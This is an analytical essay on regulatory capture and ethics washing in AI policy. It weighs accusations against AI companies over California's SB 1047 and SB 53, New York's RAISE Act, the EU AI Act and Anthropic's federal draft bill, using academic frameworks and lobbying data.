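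3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

People disagree about what the public interest is, and Carpenter and Moss don't choose between the ways of measuring it. Some people would use the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, and others would add up costs and benefits as economists do. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical substitute, the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency would count as captured if it consistently did less than its law requires because an industry had pressed it to. This method works less well when the law is vague or the industry helped to write it.

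Many well-known claims of capture would fail this standard. In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to get the new railroad commission abolished. He predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did, while satisfying the public's demand for supervision. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. But, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

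Evidence about who benefits from a rule isn't enough to prove capture either, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that the firms now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have survived because the public liked it, or because American institutions make any law hard to change.

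Carpenter and Moss doubt whether even their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, fully meets the standard. The board kept new airlines out for decades. Critics made a strong case that the board harmed the public, but proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy remains incomplete.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are now the more common mistake. Private conversations leave little evidence, and cultural capture may leave none. Insufficient evidence therefore usually means that capture is unproven, not that the agency served the public well.

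The degree of capture also affects the remedy. Suppose a safety rule would prevent 100 deaths a year at a reasonable cost, and lobbyists weaken it until it prevents 60. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. Capture is strong when the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace the whole system. Stigler's followers tended to assume strong capture and therefore to recommend deregulation. But companies can also capture an agency to block rules, weaken them or prevent their enforcement. Deregulation is a poor remedy for this kind of capture, since it may be what the companies wanted.

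### Why influence alone is not capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials adopt without industry influence is a mistake but not capture, even if it enriches AI companies, and a good rule that a company persuades them to adopt isn't capture either.

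Governments need some of this influence because companies often know things that officials don't. Suppose a company tells a legislator that the safety test in a bill won't work on its newest models. The public gains if the claim is true and the legislator substitutes a better test, but loses if the claim is false and the legislator drops the test. An observer who knew only that the two had met and that the bill had then changed couldn't tell which had happened.

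Wei and colleagues sorted 15 mechanisms of influence into five groups. In early 2024 they also held 17 interviews with experts from government, research organisations and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Group | What companies do | Mechanisms, with the number of interviews where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Take part in making policy | Advocacy (13), procedural obstruction (1) |
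| Incentive shaping | Offer officials rewards or make threats | Donations and gifts (4), private threats (0), job moves between government and industry |
| Information capture | Shape what officials know and discuss | Agenda-setting (15), information management (9), information overload (1) |
| Cultural capture | Benefit from shared identity, social ties or prestige | Status (7), group identity, relationship networks |
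| Indirect capture | Influence others who influence officials | Academic capture (10), influence on auditors, the media or public opinion |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials work on and how they think about them. For example, a company might tell legislators that any regulation would help China win an arms race, or propose its own voluntary safety policy as the model for a law. Information management includes withholding facts about how a model works or what data went into it. Academic capture means influencing researchers who then influence policymakers.

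Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were worried about its influence. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This differs from Stigler's account and from much of the public argument about AI laws, where people often accuse large companies of wanting strict rules that only they can afford to follow.

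The counts show which kinds of influence knowledgeable outsiders noticed, but not which ones worked. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so the list may have affected the answers. Agenda-setting is also such a broad category that many experts were likely to mention it. The interviews took place before the US, the UK or the EU enforced any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about enforcement, where much of the capture that weakens regulation would happen.

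The experts didn't agree on what AI regulation is for either. They named 14 goals, including innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that doesn't settle how much innovation to give up for it. So two people could agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether the result was capture.

### Counting capture in the news

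Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent categories were influence on public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaking laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and competition, or interpreting them in contentious ways. The argument that most often accompanied these mechanisms, in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

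Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. One reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence firm as economic coercion of government, but the team later decided that this label should require an explicit threat. Discussion can correct oversights, but the low initial agreement suggests that another pair of readers might have reached quite different totals.

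The choice of articles also affected the results. The researchers had collected 25 of them because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither pair of figures shows how often these things happen, since a news agency is more likely to report a lawsuit than a private meeting.

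Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, they collected evidence of action by industry but did not tie it to a shift in policy. Some of the instances do not involve any attempt to influence an official. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not captured anyone unless it also influences the authorities into allowing it. The list is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but it gives much less support to the paper's conclusion that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency.

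### Oil drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster

The US Minerals Management Service is one of the most cited examples of capture. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them, and regulated the safety of their drilling. On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper columnist who called the agency a rubber stamp for BP and a striking example of capture.

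A month after the explosion, a government watchdog reported that staff at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from oil companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. This closely resembles the bargain Laffont and Tirole described, with the job as the transfer. But a different office had approved the BP well, so the misconduct at Lake Charles doesn't explain the disaster.

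Evidence about rules is more relevant to the agency as a whole. In 2009 the agency proposed to require formal safety management plans for offshore operations. Oil companies objected, and the rule was still unfinished when the rig exploded. The industry had acted deliberately, and the resulting policy suited it. However, the proposal was only about ten months old, and US agencies often take longer than that to finish an unopposed rule.

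It is also unclear what the public interest required before the disaster. The law on offshore drilling called for both rapid development and protection of the environment, so leasing large areas was part of the agency's job. One could reasonably say that the agency should have demanded any precaution that cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. To show that the agency fell short of that standard, a critic would need to know how likely a blowout seemed in 2009, not only how bad the 2010 blowout was.

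The main rival explanation is that the agency did what elected politicians wanted. Presidents and legislators from both parties had favoured domestic oil and the revenue from it, and three weeks before the explosion President Barack Obama had announced plans to open more of the coast to drilling. Leases and revenue are also easy to count, unlike the blowouts that inspectors prevent. Like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, staff pressed for measurable results would tend to neglect the rest of their job, even if no oil company ever contacted them. Carpenter and Moss list Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, written for their volume, among those suggesting that observers have diagnosed capture too often.

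On this evidence, companies had improper influence over some inspectors, and it is plausible but unproven that capture weakened the agency's safety rules. After the disaster, the government split leasing, safety and revenue collection between separate bodies, which was a reasonable remedy whether or not capture was the cause. Wei and colleagues list an agency fulfilling only one of its two mandates as a possible outcome of capture, but under their definition this counts as capture only if industry influence caused it.

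### The American AI testing centre

The US Commerce Department has a small centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, that tests how safe new AI models are. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former government officials. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

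The centre was already weak. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

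Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both are predictions, and there is no public evidence yet that anyone has altered a test result.

Ending publication is the strongest evidence of a departure from the public interest, because customers, legislators and independent researchers can no longer learn what the centre finds. The centre might have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as those that describe a weakness hackers could exploit, but that would hardly justify withholding everything.

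There is no sign that AI companies caused these changes. OpenAI, the only company whose position the story describes, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The known pressure comes from the White House, an elected president's office dealing with part of the executive branch. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected institutions is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself, because voters can punish the politicians responsible. An informal reporting line weakens that argument, since voters can't easily judge an arrangement they know about only from anonymous sources. But the evidence so far fits political interference, which is a separate problem, better than it fits capture.

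The case would meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions if records showed that a company had asked the White House to hold back an unfavourable result, and that the White House had done so for the company's benefit. The new arrangement might make capture easier in future. Albino and colleagues argue that capture is less likely when many people share control over regulation and when outsiders can see its effects. A company that wanted to hold back a result would now have fewer people to persuade, and with no published reports, those people would be less likely to be caught.

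## Opposite accusations of capture in AI law

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company wanted strict rules that would hurt startups. A year later, Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, and safety advocates accused the company of wanting rules that were too weak.

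The first accusation is of entry-barrier capture, and the second is of weakening capture. Some scholars make a third accusation, that safety techniques themselves help companies avoid binding law. All three are claims about what companies did to particular laws, so readers can check them against what the companies asked for and what they got.

### Strict rules as a barrier to competitors

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a strict rule can serve both a moral cause and a business. Yandle, an economist, began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976 and expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

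He used the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. Regulators are also content because such laws are easy to administer.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Metcalf's main claim is about what could happen, so it doesn't establish whether any existing law is captured.

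The charge holds only if a rule costs small companies proportionally more than large ones, large companies helped bring it about, and the public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety. The first condition is often easy to meet. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any company $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup with annual sales of $10 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026.

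R Street's best evidence of a motive for capture is how competitive the market is. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under such pressure might well want protection from competition, but the same figures suggest that none has obtained it so far.

Anthropic replies that it asks for rules that spare small companies. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He adds that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV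 for AI.’*. Amodei then wrote that whether a regulation slows technology or restrains corporate power depends on its contents. Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

The exemption is a good answer to the simple version of the charge. A bootlegger gains from a Sunday closing law because it shuts other sellers and not him, but the law Anthropic supported applies to Anthropic and exempts its smallest rivals.

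A subtler version of the capture accusation is still plausible. SB 53 may cost Anthropic less than it costs large rivals that had done less, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires. But if those rivals were taking too little care, the public would want the law to make them take more. Kahn makes a related point about restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would prefer to have no rules.

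### Rules that companies weaken or block

The opposite charge is that AI companies use their influence to block, delay or weaken rules. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared this. Anyone making the charge needs evidence that a stronger rule would have served the public, that companies pressed for a weaker one, and that their pressure changed the outcome.

One of the industry's main arguments is that regulation would let China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how companies and officials both use it. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three things are true:

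1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules slow companies down substantially.
3. Being ahead improves national security by more than the missing rules harm it.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

Abiri's figures could make someone who thinks leadership matters more hostile to regulation, because even a small delay could lose a lead of only a few months. His argument works better against the belief that a country can win the race once and then relax. It also isn't enough to show capture, because many officials would worry about China even if no company had mentioned it.

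Companies don't always succeed with this argument either. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic opposed the ban, and Amodei said that selling American chips to China was a greater risk to the US lead than a state law covering only the largest companies.

The best general defence against the charge that companies weaken AI bills is that a weaker bill can be better, for example if a company has persuaded legislators not to require a test that wouldn't work.

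### Safety techniques that keep regulators away

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety technology to influence the law. They adapt a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing programs such as Napster. Wu described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. In "avoidance", a company designs its product so that the law doesn't apply or breaches are harder to detect. In "change", it gets the law altered, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can help to change the law.

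Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy and copyright. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. They used private set intersection, a kind of encryption that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Many privacy laws apply only to data that identifies a person. Because neither company could read the other's customer data, they could argue that those laws didn't cover the exchange, although Google still learned more about how its advertisements affected shoppers.

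The examples of change are closer to AI safety. One is a cycle involving evaluations, the tests that companies run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities:

1. Companies promise to add safeguards when their tests show that a model has reached a certain level, and describe the tests as rigorous.
2. They tell legislators that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Amodei called this youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
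3. They pay for research on better tests and support the government institutes that work on them.
4. The research makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which makes a binding law seem less urgent.

Another example is alignment methods that use one AI system to supervise another, with few human judgements. Yew and Judge argue that these methods can draw attention away from the people who still do much of the work and make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. They also note that a unit of the European Parliament described Anthropic's training method as ensuring that the AI follows its written principles, which no training method can guarantee.

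Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that these techniques fail to protect anyone. Encryption can keep a message private and also spare a company the cost of answering subpoenas for it. Their charge therefore differs from an accusation of cosmetic work, and a company can't refute it by showing that its safeguards are effective. The charge also isn't evidence that the safeguards are useless.

A reasonable reply to the argument about evaluations is that a test can be good enough for a company to act on this year and still be a bad thing to write into a statute that might last twenty years. A sensible law would require testing without specifying the tests. A voluntary policy can also give legislators something to copy, which is roughly what happened in California. Yew and Judge show that companies made these arguments and that the arguments could delay binding rules, but not that any legislature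 would otherwise have passed a stronger law.

### Who the thresholds cover

Most AI safety laws apply only above a certain size, measured by money or by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). These thresholds are the most direct test of the charge that these laws create barriers to entry.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million |
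| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, with agreed amendments | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Anthropic's federal draft (2026) | 10²⁵ operations | $500 million in annual revenue |

The figures for the federal draft come from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The exemption in SB 53 is less complete than Amodei's statement suggests. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, though very few startups can afford to train one.

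Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 was 130 times the $500 million limit. A successful newcomer might soon exceed that limit, since Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. But in the invented example above, compliance would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 1% of that revenue.

The entry-barrier charge is stronger against the European law because that law has no revenue test for these duties. Outside estimates put Large 2, which the French company Mistral released in 2024, above the 10²⁵ threshold. Mistral's revenue was then a small fraction of $500 million.

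Thresholds also get out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, until it reaches small companies that can't comply. He recommends regulating the companies at the frontier instead of individual models.

A second trend works in the opposite direction for compute thresholds. As methods improve, a company needs less compute to build an equally capable model. Ball puts the improvement at around 400% a year. Taken literally, that means a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to build today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about a year and a half.

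This second trend seems to be the stronger one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, which California's SB 53 also counts. If so, most of these models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the reports on them that the law would otherwise require. The company would still have to follow the rest of the law if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. So the compute threshold in the two American state laws is now more likely to miss a powerful model from a rich company than to cover a startup.

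### California's two bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required safety testing and precautions for the most expensive models. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to bar the state from suing developers before any harm occurred. In August the legislature removed the agency and limited such lawsuits to cases of imminent danger. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

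Wiener said publicly that the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, so the company's influence on them is unusually clear. It is less clear whether the amendments harmed the public. A state that can act early might prevent a disaster, but it might also punish companies for breaking rules that had little to do with safety. Amodei later told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the bill's precise tests would have gone out of date quickly. Detailed rules do have this problem, but a regulated company also has an interest in believing so.

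OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even after the changes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it protected large companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He said he objected because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies wanted the veto, but prominent academics and members of Congress had also asked for it, and there is no public evidence of who persuaded him.

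SB 53 followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not impose a general duty to make models safe. The Decoder, a news site, described Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed it, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on some of the bill's supporters. Anthropic called the bill a solid path toward thoughtful regulation.

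The company clearly influenced SB 53, since it claims credit for an early version of the revenue exemption. But the exemption makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, which is evidence against the charge that incumbents shaped the law to keep competitors out. The charge that they weakened the law fits better, because the largest companies were already voluntarily publishing the kind of frameworks it requires. Still, a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary practice, and after the veto the alternative might have been no law at all.

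SB 53 drew on a report that Newsom commissioned from a group of experts. One of the group's three leaders, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Wei and colleagues list moves like this among the mechanisms of influence, but his accepting the job after the report isn't evidence that the job affected the report.

### New York's RAISE Act

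The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows California's law closely, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, such as requiring companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

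Of the laws that passed, this one is the strongest example of capture weakening regulation. A stronger text existed, lobbyists opposed it, and the final law was weaker. Losing the ban also matters more than losing a paperwork requirement would. But Hochul had other reasons to make the change. Matching California gave companies one standard to follow instead of two, and a week before she signed, President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws. Lobbying was probably a cause, but this can't be proven without records of what persuaded her.

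### The EU AI Act and its delays

Companies began trying to influence the European Union's AI Act soon after the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Yew and Judge describe two requests Google made that year. Google wanted the law to exempt open-source software, and the final act does exempt much of it, though not for high-risk uses. Google also wanted the law to prioritize privacy technologies, which would have made it hard for the company to show regulators its training data. The final act contains no explicit exemption of that kind.

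In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, a change Mistral had lobbied for. The proposal failed, and the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide these models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet those duties. Campaign groups complained that AI developers had better access to its drafters than they did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused, saying it went further than the act. Meta's refusal is weak evidence about whether the other companies captured the code, because a code can be too strict for one company and still too lenient for the public.

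The same month, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. Critics say the Commission just adopted the industry's demand for simpler rules. But the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and several governments also wanted more time. The delay also did not apply to the main duties for frontier models, so it is weak evidence that AI developers had captured the part of the law that most concerns them.

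### Anthropic's federal draft

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill that Politico published in October 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and a court could then halt the model for 45 days. The bill would also override some state laws.

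Politico noted that the language about 50 people and $1 billion mirrors California's. But SB 53 uses those figures to define the risks a company must assess and describe, while the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. A threshold that is sensible for disclosure may be much too high for blocking a model, particularly with the word "imminent" added. For example, an official who believed a model would probably help someone build a weapon within two years might not be able to block it.

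*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. The company had a recent reason to want limits on government power. Kahn reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model in June 2026.

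Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making openly since June. After the criticism, it told reporters it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Companies are not alone in seeking to override state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that this draft also did little about the dangers of advanced AI.

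Congress has not passed Anthropic's bill, so there is no captured policy yet. The draft is good evidence of what the company would accept, which is less than many safety advocates want. It does little to support Sacks's theory that the company is trying to crush startups with regulation, because it exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue and makes it difficult for the government to block anything.

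### Who gives regulators their evidence

All of these charges assume that companies can use their knowledge to steer officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. US agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

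Businesses cited less in their comments than every other group except individuals, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

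Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 organisations, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, but this figure is based on only 117 citations.

The researchers conclude that there is little evidence that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their data don't support much more than that. A company's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge, such as how its unreleased models behave, which it can't cite and may prefer to explain in a private meeting. The study also doesn't measure what agencies do with the comments they receive. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have more influence than others on final rules, and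 that agencies leave the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they mention a comment.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Yew and Judge note that the number of companies lobbying on AI in the US more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Federal filings show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, but it also lobbies on many other subjects. These totals include staff and hired lobbyists but exclude most spending on research grants, advertising and state politics.

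Campaign money is now much larger. Leading the Future set out with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, and its opponents also have industry money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. That gift was more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Sacks could call it an investment in barriers to entry, though most of the rules at stake would also apply to Anthropic.

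The two sides opposed each other in a 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Its heavy spending reportedly failed to achieve its aim. One race can't show how much influence such money has, because much of its effect may be on people who never become targets. A state legislator considering a similar bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and if she decides against it, researchers will have no amendment or veto to study.

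## Ethics washing and ethics offices without power

A company that fears a new law can lobby against it, and can also promise to behave well without one by publishing principles, setting up an ethics board or signing a pledge. Critics call this ethics washing when the company's conduct doesn't match the promise. The term comes from greenwashing, in which a company claims to care more about the environment than its behaviour shows.

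### What counts as ethics washing

In every common definition of ethics washing, an organisation signals a commitment to ethics that its motives or conduct don't match. Under intention-based definitions, the organisation signals this commitment to get good publicity or put off regulation. Under behavioural definitions, it exaggerates what it does or fails to do what its principles require.

Suppose one company announces, purely to prevent legislation, that it won't sell face recognition to the police, and then turns down every police contract. A second company sincerely announces the same rule, but its sales staff ignore it. The first company is ethics washing if the term is defined by intention, and the second is if it is defined by behaviour. Harcourt, in *Expert Comment*, compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, which implies a bad motive. The behavioural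 definition is more practical because outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives.

Both accounts require a company to signal that it is ethical. A third company that sells face recognition to anyone who pays, and never mentions ethics, may do more harm than the other two, but it isn't ethics washing. The charge compares a company's conduct with its own claims, so it doesn't depend on which ethical theory is correct. A company that advertises only that it obeys the law, and does obey it, has kept its word. How closely conduct must match the claims is a matter of degree, and nearly every organisation falls a little short.

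Ethics washing therefore differs from cosmetic safety work. A company that promises to run a useless test on every new model, and runs it, may be doing cosmetic work, but it has kept its promise.

### Google's council and the test of power

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its published AI principles to hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's development teams were free to ignore. Google employees and outside critics objected to some of the members, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

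Many commentators treated the episode as a clear case of ethics washing. The objections to the members don't support that charge, since a council can have bad members and great influence. The better argument is that the council would have had no power, meaning the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. In 1971 the organisation theorist David Hickson and his colleagues explained what gives one part of an organisation power over the rest. Their theory provides a test for ethics offices, with three conditions:

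1. The office copes with uncertainty on the organisation's behalf. Nobody knows in advance how users or regulators will react to a new AI product, and the office makes decisions that help to manage this.
2. The organisation would find the office hard to replace, for example because its members understand both ethics and the technology and can work with engineers.
3. The office is central. Its work connects with the work of many other units, and the organisation's main business would soon suffer if the office closed.

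An office needs all three to some degree. If it lacks any of them it is merely symbolic, however thoughtful its members are.

Google's council would have failed most clearly on the third condition. No team needed its approval to carry on, and it would have met only once a quarter, too rarely to follow the daily work of a large company. It would have managed little uncertainty, because other people would still have made every decision. Its members might have been hard to replace, but their expertise would have given them no power, because nobody had to listen to them. These are judgements about the council's design, since it closed before anyone could see it work. Google carried on undisturbed without it, but that proves very little, because no council could have become indispensable in nine days.

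The third condition may seem strange for an office whose job includes saying no. Closing a payroll department leaves staff unpaid, whereas closing an office that vetoes dangerous products may only let the company move faster. An ethics office usually becomes central because others make its approval valuable. Governments can fine companies that release products without a proper review, customers can refuse to buy them, and investors or employees who are hard to replace can threaten to leave. Ethics offices are therefore likely to be weakest where there is no law, which is also where companies most often offer them as a substitute for it.

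One objection is that the test asks too much. Even a powerless office might put up posters about fairness, and an engineer who reads one might check her data more carefully. That would help, but the company couldn't honestly advertise it as oversight.

Outsiders can look for signs that an ethics office has power. The most important are whether it has ever refused a project or forced a major change, and whether the project team complied. A company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer such questions. Refusing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing, though a company might also stay silent for legal reasons or because it handles inquiries poorly.

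An office can pass the test and still be part of ethics washing. It may have too few people. Suppose six reviewers can each examine ten projects a year, and the company starts 900. If the company advertises that it reviews its AI projects for fairness, the claim is false for 840 of them. Another office may be selectively committed, enforcing its rules except when a deadline is close. Everyone involved may sincerely believe that the products they let through were safe. The co-opted office is the worst case, since it uses its power to help conceal wrongdoing. It might insist on consent forms for research subjects while burying a complaint that would cost the company a lot of money. An investigator trying to tell these cases apart would want to see the office's budget, a record of the exceptions it granted, and the rules on who can dismiss its members. The same evidence is relevant to safety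 teams inside AI companies.

### Europe's guidelines and the missing red lines

Governments can also use ethics as a substitute for law. In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which 52 experts had spent nine months writing. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, said that companies had created an "industry" of ethics washing, according to Times Higher Education. He meant that they cultivate ethical debates in order to delay regulation.

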